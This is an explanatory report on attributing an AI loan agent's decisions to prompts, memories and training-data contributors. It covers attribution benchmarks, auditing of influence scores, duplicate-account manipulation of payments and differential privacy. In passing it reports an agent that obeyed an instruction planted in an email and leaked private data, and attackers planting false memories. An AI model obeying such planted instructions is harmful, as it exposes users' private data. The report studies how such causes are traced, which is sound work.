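Here a is the action and C₁ to Cᵢ are the first i entries. Suppose the model declines with probability 0.01 given only the application, 0.02 after the policy is added, 0.40 after the statement and 0.80 after the summary. With natural logarithms, the policy scores 0.69, the statement 3.00 and the summary 0.69, so the statement looks decisive.

The method then scores each sentence in the highest-scoring entries by adding two numbers. The first is how far the log probability of the action falls without the sentence. The second is how the action's log probability given only that sentence compares with its log probability given the full history up to that point.

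Qian and colleagues tested this on eight runs they had designed. In one, they set up a financial assistant to favour extreme frugality. A user told it that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800, and the assistant later recommended a $1,000 office chair. The method scored the user's message about the laptop highest and picked out the sentence about the $800. In another run, an agent obeyed an instruction planted in an email and leaked private data, and the method picked out that instruction.

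These examples are persuasive, but the measured evidence is thin. Five people marked the sentences they thought had most likely contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only the sentences that all five marked. The method's top sentence was one of these 93.75 per cent of the time, a rate of 15 in 16. This figure covers only the choice of a sentence within an entry the method had already selected. It also measures agreement with human judgement, not the sentence's effect on the agent.

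The scores also depend on the order of the entries. Deleting the bank statement from the finished prompt might lower the probability of a refusal only from 0.80 to 0.75, because the summary repeats the statement's most important contents. The statement scores 0.06 by this leave-one-out measure, compared with 3.00 when the model receives the entries in order.

### Tests on recorded runs

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures on a benchmark of 1,351 runs. Language models helped label one main cause of the agent's behaviour in each run, and people reviewed the labels. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

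| Agent's behaviour | Entries revealed in order | One entry left out |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the user's task | 62.1 per cent | 37.2 per cent |
| Took an unsafe action | 34.1 per cent | 54.1 per cent |
| Refused an unsafe request | 15.4 per cent | 69.7 per cent |
| All runs | 36.9 per cent | 53.7 per cent |

The loan refusal belongs in the first row, since the agent was doing the job the lender gave it. Revealing the entries in order seems to work better in that row, but 117 of its 409 runs were almost trivial because the cause came immediately before the action and there was hardly anything else to choose from. On the other 292, the scores fell to 46.9 and 12.0 per cent. Both methods also did worse on the other two kinds of behaviour when other entries came between the cause and the action. For unsafe actions, the leave-one-out score fell from 85.2 to 36.8 per cent.

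Labelling a single main cause doesn't work well in the baker's case. If the policy rules out anyone with a missed payment, the refusal depends on both the rule and the reported payment, so calling either one the main cause would be arbitrary.

The engineer can avoid this problem by asking a narrower question. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) introduces A3Bench, a set of 1,396 questions about recorded actions. If an agent cancels a flight, an auditor might ask which rule allowed the cancellation or where the booking number came from, and the answers are in different parts of the same run. Other questions are about the effects of an earlier failure or the origin of unsafe behaviour.

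Liu and colleagues ran several methods on three small models. The method that reveals the entries in order ranked the right source first for 0.1 to 26 per cent of questions, depending on the model. The method that leaves one entry out did so for 32 to 45 per cent. These tests were harsh because neither method was given the question, and both had to use models other than the one that had acted.

Their own system measures how strongly each word in the history affects a small model's preference for the actual action over an alternative, and gives more weight to words related to the question. It combines the rankings from three such models, and another small model chooses between the leading candidates when the rankings differ. The system found the right source for 64.5 per cent of the questions, compared with 60.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large commercial models they tested.

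The system correctly identified the rule behind an action 85.9 per cent of the time, but the origin of a value only 36.5 per cent of the time. Claude correctly identified the origin of a value 67.7 per cent of the time. In nearly three-quarters of its mistakes about values, the system selected a later mention of the value. In one run, it selected the step in which the agent reused a customer's ZIP code, although the agent had first found the code in an earlier order.

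A good score on A3Bench shows that a method can follow information through a visible record, not that it can identify what happened inside the model. Liu and colleagues make this distinction, and one of their results illustrates it. Some small models predicted the agent's actions poorly but still ranked the sources better than the model that had acted. The labels are also open to some dispute, since at least one reviewer questioned the source in 17.6 per cent of cases, where another source was also plausible.

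### Citations and memories

A citation can fail in similar ways. Suppose the baker's refusal letter cites section 4 of the lending policy. The model generated that citation along with the rest of the letter, and the agent may not have opened the policy. The run record would show whether it did. Even if the agent opened the policy, section 4 might apply only to payments more than 30 days late, and someone would have to read the section to notice. Wang and colleagues use the term "attributable hallucination" for content that comes from a source that doesn't support it.

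Section 4 might also justify the refusal but have had no effect on it, because the model would have declined the baker anyway. To find out, the engineer would have to remove the section and rerun the call.

Memory can be harder to check than a cited document. Suppose the agent handled a florist's application in January and saved a note that local shops often miss payments in winter. In March it retrieves the note while assessing the baker. If the note has no date and no link to the earlier run, the engineer can't tell whether it was based on one florist or a thousand shops.

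In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) list provenance, meaning an item's source, date and changes, among six properties that matter for anything an agent stores. They warn that condensing old memories can remove names and dates that a later action needs. A stale memory can also override newer evidence, and an attacker can plant a false one that takes effect long after the session ends. In the 435 works they reviewed, researchers focused more on storing and retrieving memories than on controlling, correcting or deleting them.

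Memory also complicates the link to training data. If the lender removed Ben's records and trained a new adapter in February, his data could still affect the baker through the January note, which the old adapter had helped to write. A complete trace would need the hash of the adapter that helped to write each memory as well as the hash of the one in use.

### Joining the run to the training data

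The baker's refusal can now be drawn as a graph, in which each item depends on those indented below it:

```
Refusal
└─ Final model call
   ├─ Prompt
   │  ├─ Baker's application
   │  ├─ Lending policy (version and hash)
   │  ├─ Bank statement (hash)
   │  └─ Summary of the statement
   │     └─ Earlier call to the same model
   └─ Model
      ├─ Adapter (hash)
      │  └─ Training ledger
      │     └─ Loan dataset (Merkle root)
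      │        ├─ Ana: 500 records
      │        ├─ Ben: 300 records
      │        └─ Chen: 200 records
      └─ Base model (hash)
         └─ Training data largely unknown
```

The adapter's hash links the run record to the training ledger. The run record contains the hash of the adapter that the agent used, and the ledger ends with a commitment to the finished weights. If the hash and the commitment match, the engineer has the ledger for this adapter and can trust it as far as the lender's proof of training allows. The Merkle root in the ledger then identifies the dataset, and the contribution records identify Ana, Ben and Chen.

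These connections don't show which items made a difference. To compare the bank statement with Ben's records, the engineer has to measure their effects on the same scale.

### Choosing the quantity to attribute

If a fixed rule compares a risk estimate with a limit, the estimate is a natural quantity to attribute. In this run, however, the model chooses directly between declining and approving the loan. A suitable quantity is then:

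D = log p(decline) − log p(approve)

D is positive when a refusal is more likely than an approval. If the probability of refusal is 0.80 and the probability of approval is 0.20, D is log 4, or 1.39. The next table adds the probability of approval to the earlier example.

| Last entry revealed | p(decline) | p(approve) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 0.01 | 0.03 | −1.10 |
| Policy | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.41 |
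| Bank statement | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Summary | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.39 |

Before the model has the bank statement, it will probably request it, so neither decision is likely. The statement raises log p(decline) by 3.00, but most of that increase comes from making either decision more likely, since it also raises log p(approve) by 2.12. It therefore raises D by only 0.88, slightly less than the 0.92 for the summary. An engineer using D would have good reason to read the summary closely and might find the mistake in it.

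The alternative has to suit the question. If the baker wants to know why the agent didn't pass the case to a loan officer, the engineer should replace p(approve) with the probability of passing it on. D can also serve as the output in an influence formula or in a comparison between retrained models, so it can be used on both sides of the graph.

The answer still depends on how much of the run the engineer includes. Suppose the lender retrains the adapter without Ben's records, and the engineer reruns only the final call with the original summary. If the probability of refusal falls to 0.60 and that of approval rises to 0.40, D falls from 1.39 to 0.41. By this measure Ben's records contributed 0.98, but the model would still probably have declined the baker without them.

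Without Ben's records, though, the model might have written a different summary. To include that effect, the engineer needs the probability of a refusal over the whole run:

p(decline) = Σ p(h) p(decline | h)

Here h stands for each history that could lead up to the final call. The histories in the table below differ only in whether the summary correctly describes the returned payment.

| | With Ben's records | Without them |
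|---|---|---|
| Probability of the false summary | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| p(decline) after the false summary | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| p(decline) after a correct summary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| p(decline) over the whole run | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| D over the whole run | 1.05 | −1.39 |

Ben's records now contribute about 2.4, and leaving them out would probably have changed the decision. Both 0.98 and 2.4 are correct. The 0.98 measures the records' effect once the false summary exists, while the 2.4 also includes their part in producing that summary. The 2.4 is closer to what the baker wants to know.

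Rerunning everything is also harder than rerunning one call. A retrained model may generate a request for a document that the original never opened, and the run record contains no reply to that request. NovaFabric has a mode that replays a run from stored model responses, and it did this without calling a live model in all ten test scenarios. Only two of the ten workloads that used tools finished, because the system couldn't yet supply stored tool results. Even with those results, this mode wouldn't measure Ben's influence, because it reuses the original model's responses.

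### Where the join breaks

The graph assumes that the lender has the weights. Many agents use a closed model that runs on its provider's computers. The printing agent at Oak Ridge calls GPT-4o this way, so its operators can record the model's name but can't hash weights they never receive. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that the weights behind an agent can change without notice. A provider could sign each response together with a hash of the weights, but an auditor would still need the provider's training ledger to trace the response back to training data. Outsiders also can't retrain the model or compute its gradients.

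A lender with its own weights might still fail to record which ones it used. The first version of PROV-AGENT's software saves a model's name, provider and settings, and leaves detailed version information as a possible extension. If the lender replaced the adapter on the day of the refusal and the run record contains only the name "loan model", the engineer can't tell which training ledger applies.

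A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, so the refusal is one of several possible results. If the original model declines the baker in 74 per cent of runs, a single new run that ends in approval shows very little. If the engineer completes 200 runs with Ben's records and 200 without, the difference in D would have a standard error of about 0.24, small enough to detect an effect of 2.4. If one loan record changed D by 0.01, detecting it would take about 400,000 runs of each kind. Saving the random seed can help reproduce the original refusal, but it doesn't show how likely that refusal was.

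Some training data has no outside contributor. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts practice tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the lender trained its agent on 10,000 of the agent's own attempts, no contribution record would exist for them. The training ledger could list the attempts, the model version that made each one, the tasks and the scoring rule. If the scoring rule penalised bad loans much more than missed good ones, it might have made the agent more likely to refuse the baker, whatever was in the loan records.

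Ben could still have had an indirect effect. The model that made the attempts might have learned from his records, or the lender might have used his borrowers' histories as practice tasks. An influence estimate for a fixed dataset would miss this effect, as it would with a lender that retrains each year on the loans it granted.

No published system appears to have both linked an agent's action to the contributors of the training data and tested that link. NovaFabric can store hashes of models and datasets, but it covers only the observable behaviour of the agent and its tools. OpenLedger claims to link outputs to contributors but has not published a test. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a framework for the whole chain, with minimum fields for each stage and an entry whenever one agent hands work to another.

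It is hard to be sure that nobody has done this, because the field is new and scattered. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of evidence even within a single run, but they gathered their 71 works by following citations and warn that their list isn't exhaustive. The lender could already link the run record to the training ledger for its own adapter by saving the same hash in both. Reliably measuring how much each contributor's data affected the refusal would be much harder.

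## Checking attribution scores, manipulation and privacy

The lender is best placed to calculate each contributor's influence because it has the records, the weights and the computers. If it also pays contributors according to their scores, it has a reason to report false scores. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Neel and Pawelczyk, 2025) describes two ways to cheat. A developer that pays a fixed amount per point could halve every score and save half the money, or it could slightly raise the scores of contributors it favours.

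Recording attribution scores on a ledger doesn't make them correct, and the hashes will match even if the scores were wrong when recorded. In a small test by Xu and colleagues, influence scores had a rank correlation of −0.93 with the measured effect of removing each source, so they ranked the sources in nearly reverse order. Xu and colleagues suggest that the tiny dataset and a poor curvature estimate were to blame, but the cause may be simpler. Their formula gives a negative score to data that lowers the model's error, so sorting from highest to lowest would put the most useful source last.

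### Checking scores by retraining

An auditor can retrain the adapter on different parts of the pool and check whether the scores predict the results. In Karchmer and colleagues' protocol, each record i has a score aᵢ, and xᵢ is 1 if a training run includes the record and −1 if it doesn't. Apart from a constant, the scores predict the output f, such as the probability of refusing the baker, by a simple sum:

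f(x) ≈ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_N x_N

The error of a set of scores is the average squared difference between the prediction and the actual output, over random selections of records.

An auditor can't catch a cheat by measuring this error alone. If the lender's scores have an error of 0.22, that might be the lowest possible, since a sum can't describe every model. But the best scores might have an error of only 0.022, and the lender might have reported half of each. The auditor therefore has to estimate the lowest error that any scores could achieve, without redoing all the work of finding the best scores.

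In 2022, Saunshi and colleagues published a way to estimate the lowest possible error of attribution scores that assume records' effects add up. The method trains pairs of models on two selections of records, multiplies the two models' outputs and averages the products over many pairs. A number ρ describes how closely the selections match, from 0 for independent selections to 1 for identical ones. If the records' effects add up, the average product rises in a straight line with ρ. If the records interact, the line curves upwards. The lowest possible error is the gap at ρ = 1 between the actual average and a straight line extended from small values of ρ.

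The protocol has four steps:

1. The auditor sends the lender a list of random selections of records, with a random seed for each, and secretly marks some of them for checking.
2. The lender trains a model on every selection and returns the weights, along with its scores.
3. The auditor repeats the marked runs and rejects the scores if any result doesn't match.
4. The auditor uses the lender's models to estimate the lowest possible error, and trains more models itself to estimate the error of the lender's scores. It accepts the scores if the two errors are close enough.

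A lender that falsifies many runs will probably fail the third step, while falsifying only a few hardly changes the estimate in the fourth.

The auditor's work grows as 1/ε², where ε is the extra error the auditor will tolerate, and the number of models it requests from the lender grows as 1/ε³. The uncertainty in an average of m results shrinks as 1/√m, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many runs. The number of runs the auditor needs doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more people in a large country than in a small one.

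These numbers can still be large. For a probability of refusal, ε = 0.01 allows predictions that typically differ from those of the best scores by ten percentage points. At that tolerance, ignoring constant factors, the auditor would need about 10,000 runs and the lender about a million. At ten minutes a run on one GPU, the auditor's runs would take 69 days and the lender's 19 years. An auditor of this pool would do better to repeat the whole calculation. Removing the 1,000 loan records one at a time would take only 1,000 runs, and computing exact Shapley values for the three contributors would take seven, before any repeats with different random seeds.

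The protocol makes more sense for a small adapter trained on records from a million contributors than for a large base model, which most auditors couldn't afford to retrain even ten times. Karchmer and colleagues prove their guarantees but report no experiments. Their proof assumes that repeating a run with the same seed gives the same result. When rounding prevents an exact match, they suggest comparing the models' outputs.

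### What a verified score measures

A score that passes this check is close to the best that a sum can do, which may not be very good. Suppose that one record, of a bakery's unpaid loan, decides the baker's case, and that Ana and Chen each hold a copy. The agent refuses the baker if the training data includes at least one copy, and otherwise approves the loan. If each copy has an even chance of being in a training run, the best possible scores give these predictions:

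| Copies in the training data | Actual probability of refusal | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |

No other sum has a lower average error, so the auditor should accept these scores. But they predict a probability above 1. They also imply that removing Ana's copy from the full pool would lower the probability of refusal by 0.5, when removing it would change nothing.

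The lender could also submit accurate scores for the wrong output. For example, scores for the adapter's average accuracy might pass every check without showing why the agent refused the baker.

### Copies and extra accounts

Ana and Chen each get a leave-one-out score of zero, because removing either copy leaves the other. Each gets a Shapley value of one half, because when contributors join in a random order, whoever brings the first copy gets all the credit, and Ana and Chen are equally likely to be first.

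Now Ana opens a second account and submits another copy. Each of the three accounts has a one-in-three chance of being first, so Ana's share rises to two-thirds and Chen's falls to one-third, although the model is no better. If Ana had nine accounts, she would get 90 per cent. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) uses a case in which one of two identical sellers adds a copy to show that the Shapley value isn't a sufficient test of fairness for goods that people can copy freely.

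A Sybil attack uses several false identities to influence a system. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes how buyers can also carry out such an attack by submitting low bids from several accounts to push prices down.

Contributors can earn more by opening extra accounts, even when nobody copies any data. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider two contributors whose data is useful only in combination, so each gets half the payment. If one of them splits their data between two accounts and the model needs all three parts, each account gets a third, so that contributor gets two-thirds. They use this case to prove that no payment rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also guarantee that extra accounts never increase a contributor's total payment.

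### Defences against false accounts

One defence against copying is to group identical or very similar records before valuing them. Burnat and Davidson do this, collapsing exact duplicates and calculating a value for each group. In their test on a simple classifier with eight contributors, a contributor who spread copies over several accounts received 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times with grouping. Grouping didn't help against a contributor who divided different records among three accounts. That contributor received 1.60 times the honest payment without grouping and 1.61 times with it.

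The network also has to divide each group's payment. If it pays every account in the group equally, Ana's two accounts get two-thirds again. The data alone can't establish whether identical records from two accounts came from one person or two.

It's also hard to decide how similar two records must be before the network groups them. A strict threshold misses altered copies, while a loose one combines records from independent contributors. In one of Burnat and Davidson's tests, a loose threshold raised the gain from splitting data to 1.84. Thresholds of 0.90 and above stopped the near-copy attack for photographs, but only thresholds of 0.90 and below stopped it for news articles. In the loan pool, genuine loans to two similar bakers might look like copies of each other. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes an earlier proposal to reduce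 payments for similar data, which could penalise honest contributors in the same way.

Another option is to use a different measure, such as the Banzhaf value, which averages a contributor's effect over every combination of the others, weighted equally. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that, when extra copies add nothing and data becomes less useful as more arrives, copying can't raise a contributor's total Banzhaf or leave-one-out score. The table applies this to the bakery record.

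| Measure | One account each: Ana, Chen | Ana has two accounts: Ana, Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4 |
| Banzhaf, scaled to pay out the whole fee | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |

Under the Banzhaf value, Ana's second account doesn't raise her total score, but it still halves Chen's. The scores then add up to only three-quarters. If the network scales them up to pay out the whole fee, Ana again gets two-thirds of it.

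The survey of data markets also describes a method that values a dataset by its variety, which copies don't increase. This makes it harder to inflate the dataset's value by duplicating data, but the method doesn't measure the data's effect on any decision.

Charging for each account makes false accounts less profitable. If the bakery record earns $600 in fees, a second account brings Ana another $100, a third $50 and a fourth $30. A charge of $40 per account would therefore make the fourth unprofitable. Identity checks would let the network treat all her accounts as one, though she could still ask a friend to open another. As Burnat and Davidson note, better evidence of where data came from leaves contributors with less privacy.

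A contributor might also alter genuine records to raise their scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with image classifiers and text generators, using only small changes to real data. The contributor's share of the payments rose to between 185 and 643 per cent of its original level. In these tests, only the highest-scoring records for each case were paid, which may have made small changes more profitable than if every record earned something. Removing duplicates wouldn't help, since the altered records needn't be copies of anything else in the pool.

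Paying by quantity can reward duplicated data. When Xu and colleagues duplicated some noisy text, it rose in rankings based on the amount of data. Their combined score, which also considers quality and estimated effect, ranked the same source first before and after the duplication. The test was very small and covered only one simple kind of manipulation.

### Payment by influence

The incentive to manipulate scores grows with the money that depends on them. *GenAI Systems Should Implement Contribution-Aware Revenue Sharing for Data Providers*, Zhang's position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that developers should pay for data in proportion to its measurable effect on a model's outputs. In Zhang's example, a provider with a 20 per cent influence on an output receives $2 when the user brings in $10.

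If the provider raised that score to 185 per cent of its true value, the payment would be $3.70. Over 100,000 payments, the provider would gain $170,000, while a developer that halved the score would save $100,000. Zhang asks for payments that outsiders can audit and for faster influence estimates that cover every stage from pretraining to distillation. The proposal won't work without both, and neither is available yet for large models.

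*AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) combines valuation, data rights and payment in one system, and reports that its payments agree more closely with human judgements of what each contributor should receive. This agreement may make the payments more acceptable, but it is weak evidence that they reflect influence, because people can't observe influence directly either.

Zhang lists two opposing views. One is that fair use, an exception in US copyright law, lets developers train on protected work without paying. *Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) describes the supporting argument that technological progress depends on this freedom. The other view is that people will create less good work without strong rights over it. If other US courts follow the fair-use ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a developer that acquires its books lawfully might have no legal duty to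 share revenue.

The second view is that a single licence fee is enough. A fee agreed before training doesn't depend on a score, so there is no score to manipulate or calculation to audit. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024) raises the main objection, which is that nobody knows at the time of training which data will be in demand. In an extreme case, 1 per cent of the data might account for everything the model generates.

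Existing deals don't seem to solve the problem. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2025) examined 73 public deals and found that the documented royalties to creators round to zero. This is a good reason to negotiate better terms, but it doesn't show that paying creators by their data's influence would be fairer, especially while the party that pays also calculates the influence scores.

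### Differential privacy and traceability

The borrowers in the loan records gain nothing from these payments, and may not want anyone to discover that they are in the pool. Differential privacy limits how much a result can reveal about any one record. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results:

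P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

This ε is separate from the auditor's tolerance. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. At ε = 3, the factor is about 20. Developers usually get this protection by limiting the size of each record's gradient and adding random noise at every training step. This method gives a slightly weaker guarantee, with a tiny chance of failure.

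Strong privacy protection makes individual records hard to trace. Suppose the agent refuses the baker in 74 per cent of runs, averaged over newly trained adapters. At ε = 0.1, removing one record could move that figure only to somewhere between 71.3 and 76.5 per cent, because the limit applies to approvals as well as refusals. To detect even the largest change allowed, the engineer would need about 2,000 adapters trained with the record and 2,000 without it. The borrower wouldn't have much privacy if the adapter's behaviour made it easy to tell whether the record had been in the training data.

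The lender has more information than an outsider. It could replay the original run with the same noise but without the record, and measure the difference for that particular adapter. It would have to keep the noise secret, because the guarantee depends on nobody else knowing it. This conflicts with the auditing protocol, in which the auditor chooses the random seeds. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the lender added the noise correctly without revealing it, but this would require more computation.

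Tracing by contributor avoids part of the conflict. If k records change together, the limit on the factor grows to e^(kε). For Ben's 300 records at ε = 0.1, that is e^30, or about ten trillion, which is no limit in practice. The lender could therefore protect each borrower and still find that Ben's records together made the refusal more likely. To give Ben the same protection, the lender would have to apply the limit to all his records together, which would make his influence as hard to trace as a single record's.

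The noise also makes the model less accurate, as in the handwritten-digit experiment that OpenMined cites. With only 1,000 loan records, the noise needed for ε = 0.1 might hide most of the patterns the lender wants the adapter to learn.

### What published scores reveal

Private training protects the borrowers only from people who study the adapter. Publishing scores calculated from the original records releases further information about those records.

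Suppose Ana is the only contributor with the bakery record in March, and its leave-one-out score is 1. If Chen joins in April and the score falls to 0, Ana can infer that Chen's data probably includes the same loan. She could infer the same from a Shapley value, which would fall from 1 to one half. Ana could also submit a record about someone else and check its score for signs that the pool already contained data about that person. This is a form of membership inference, which means working out whether particular data was in a training set.

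Checking the scores can expose even more. In Karchmer and colleagues' protocol, the auditor needs the records to repeat the training runs. It also receives many models trained on known subsets of those records, and comparing these models could show the effects of particular borrowers' records.

Publishing one score per contributor would hide the scores of individual records, but a single unusual record could still noticeably change a contributor's total. The network can hide such changes by adding random noise to the total. If no record can move Ben's score by more than 0.1 points, noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 0.1/ε makes the published score ε-differentially private. At ε = 0.1, the scale is 1 point and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Ben's Shapley value of 7 points would still be clearly above zero, but the noise would obscure Ana's value of −1.

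However, a limit as low as 0.1 points would be hard to prove for an adapter trained in the usual way. Publishing scores repeatedly also weakens the protection. If the network published Ben's scores for ten decisions, the total ε could reach 1, which allows a factor of about 2.7.

The lender could instead retrain inside secure hardware, which would release only the noisy scores and a signed statement identifying the program it ran. The auditor wouldn't need to see the records or trust the lender's arithmetic. For a pool this small, that looks more practical than the interactive protocol.

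Karchmer and colleagues point out that proving a program ran correctly doesn't prove that its scores are accurate, because the lender might have supplied unrepresentative selections of records. The program could avoid this by selecting the records itself from the dataset the lender had committed to. But it would still give Ana two-thirds of the payment for her duplicate records if the network had set it to calculate ordinary Shapley values for each account.

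Payments can also reveal scores that the network never publishes. If a smart contract divides each fee according to exact scores, anyone can calculate those scores from the transfers, and the ledger keeps the transfers even after the contributor deletes a borrower's record. A single monthly payment based on noisy scores would reveal less.

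## What a person can learn from a trace

Suppose the contribution records are accurate, the lender has proved which data it trained on, the run record is complete, and an auditor has confirmed the influence scores. The baker, Ben, the lender's engineer and a judge could all examine the same trace, but each would need a different part of it.

| Person | Most useful part of the trace | What they could do with it |
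|---|---|---|
| Baker | The policy, bank statement and summary that the agent used | Correct a mistake, or meet the policy's conditions and apply again |
| Ben | The influence of his 300 records | Check his payment |
| Engineer | Influence scores for single records, with the training ledger | Remove bad records, retrain and test |
| Judge | The signed run record and the policy in force that day | Decide whether the lender followed its policy and the law |

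Ben can do little about the refusal. Even if he thinks it was unfair and withdraws his records, the lender's existing adapter stays the same. The judge may not need the training data, because the bank statement and the summary are enough to show that the agent mistook a returned payment for a missed one. The training data matters more if the baker claims the model discriminates against a district, since the judge might then want to know where the model learned to do so.

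### Three answers to "why was I declined?"

Suppose this time that the agent read everything correctly and refused the baker because of an irregular income. The lender could explain the refusal in three ways:

1. **A ranked list:** "Loan records 612, 87 and 903 had the most influence on your result."
2. **Contributors' shares:** "Ben's data accounted for 58 per cent of the influence, Chen's for 33 per cent and Ana's for 8 per cent."
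3. **A reason:** "Your income was below $4,000 in two of the last six months, and our policy requires at least $4,000 in every month."

The baker can act on the reason by showing that the statement left out some income or by applying again after six better months. The ranked list consists of loans to other people, which the baker can't change and may not be allowed to see.

The shares are also misleading. They come from the Shapley values calculated earlier, which were 7 points for Ben, −1 for Ana and −4 for Chen. These add up to 2, so as percentages of the total they would be 350, −50 and −200. The figures in the lender's answer come from ignoring the minus signs, which makes Chen's records look responsible for a third of the refusal even though they made a refusal less likely.

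Even with more accurate scores, the list and the shares wouldn't give the baker a reason for the decision, because the scores measure the effect of changing the training data rather than the application. Let f(x, T) be the risk estimate for an application x from a model trained on data T. An attribution score compares f(x, T) with f(x, T′), where T′ is T with some records removed. The baker wants to know how the same model would assess a different application x′, such as one with a steadier income, which means comparing f(x, T) with f(x′, T).

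For example, Ben's most influential records might be 12 unpaid loans to businesses that all had irregular incomes and were all in the baker's district. The model could have learned from them to mark down either irregular incomes or the district, and the ranked list could look the same in both cases. To find out which, the engineer can edit the application and run it again, without using the training records. If a steady income lowers the estimate from 24 to 16 per cent and a different postcode leaves it at 24, the income mattered.

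The result still doesn't justify the decision. If the model marks down irregular incomes and the lender's policy doesn't mention them, the engineer has found a fault. The ranked list may then show which records led the model to do this.

### Why lists of records are hard to read

*Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026), by Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of copyright licences, considers how AI developers could credit their sources. Creative Commons warns that a long list of links or filenames might help other developers but be incomprehensible to everyone else. The warning is about models trained on millions of websites, but even a list of ten loans can be hard to use.

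Influence is often spread over many records. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) reports that no small set of examples was critical for a network to learn a concept. Suppose the ten loans at the top of the baker's list together raised the estimate by 0.3 percentage points. Even if the baker proved all ten records false, the estimate would fall only from 24 to 23.7 per cent, still above the limit of 20.

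Influential records can also look irrelevant. If the list included a loan to a florist in another city, the baker might conclude that the scores were nonsense or that the lender was hiding the real reason. Either could be true, but the florist's loan might also have taught the model something about seasonal businesses. In the experiments on subliminal learning, lists of numbers carried a trait that even careful readers could not have seen.

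Privacy makes the list even harder to interpret. The records describe other people's debts, so the lender would have to remove names and probably the amounts, dates and types of business. The baker might then receive only "Record 612, +0.08", and couldn't compare that loan with their own application or argue that the two cases differ.

A visible source may not identify the right person. Creative Commons points out that a developer may know only the address of a web page, which could contain one person's article, other people's comments and a third party's photographs. The policy and the bank statement, the documents the baker most needs, are easier to credit because the agent opened them during the run.

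### How people respond to training examples

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues studied explanations for decisions much like the baker's. Participants read invented cases in which a computer had refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, among other things. One type of explanation described the most similar person in the training data and what had happened to them. The others gave the weight of each fact about the applicant, the changes that would have altered the result, or statistics about people of the same age, sex or income.

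In the first part of the study, 19 people described their reactions. Several objected to judging someone by another person's history, and one pointed out that the similar person might have done badly for unrelated reasons. Participants were more willing to accept a refusal that came with an alternative, such as applying for a smaller loan.

The researchers then ran two online experiments. In the first, 325 people each saw a single type of explanation, or none, for 12 cases. The type made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. In the second, 65 people compared all four types for the same applicant. They rated the process as less fair when the explanation was a similar case than when it listed changes that would have altered the result. For loans, they also thought the applicant deserved the refusal less.

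This suggests that people find a similar case a poor justification when they can compare it with a better one. It is weaker evidence about a baker who receives only one explanation. The researchers also wrote the explanations instead of taking them from a working model. They measured opinions of fairness, not understanding, and a good explanation of an unfair decision should lower the decision's fairness rating.

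Engineers have different needs. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten people who worked with machine learning in areas such as health care and recruitment. None of them had heard of training-data attribution. The developers saw bad data as a main cause of faults, while people who only used the systems generally had little interest in the training data. These users were professionals such as recruitment staff rather than people a system had refused, so the baker might be more curious.

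Nguyen and colleagues then gave 31 developers two imaginary debugging tasks, one for an app that recognised birds and one for an app that scored borrowers. Each app had made a mistake, and the developers set up a tool to show the training records that would best help them understand it. They could ask for between one and ten records. They chose ten about 64 per cent of the time, and nobody chose just one. The developers wanted enough records to test their own theories of what had gone wrong.

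Those theories also affected which change to the training data the developers wanted to explore. Removing records made up 38 per cent of choices, giving them more weight 39 per cent, and changing their labels 23 per cent. Leave-one-out scores for single records don't match what most of these developers wanted. The study recorded their preferences but not whether the chosen records helped them find the fault. Some participants tried every setting and picked the one that improved performance most.

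A loan officer who reviews the agent's advice has to decide whether to follow it. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) tested explanations that showed two similar training examples, with the AI system's prediction and the correct answer for each. These explanations made people less likely to follow bad advice, and people working with the system did better than either alone. The correct answers may have helped, since a loan officer who learns that the model misjudged a similar bakery has a reason to doubt its advice.

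*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), however, found that people were worse at relying on their own judgement when they saw explanations with examples than when they saw none. It warns that good examples can persuade people to accept unreliable recommendations. For instance, a loan officer who sees that a very similar bakery failed to repay might stop looking for differences.

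The lender could help the baker more directly by showing how much of the training data was relevant to the application. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users want from explanations, some participants wanted to see where their case lay among the training data. If only nine of the 1,000 loans had gone to bakers, the baker would have a good argument for asking a person to review the application.

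### Trust in citations

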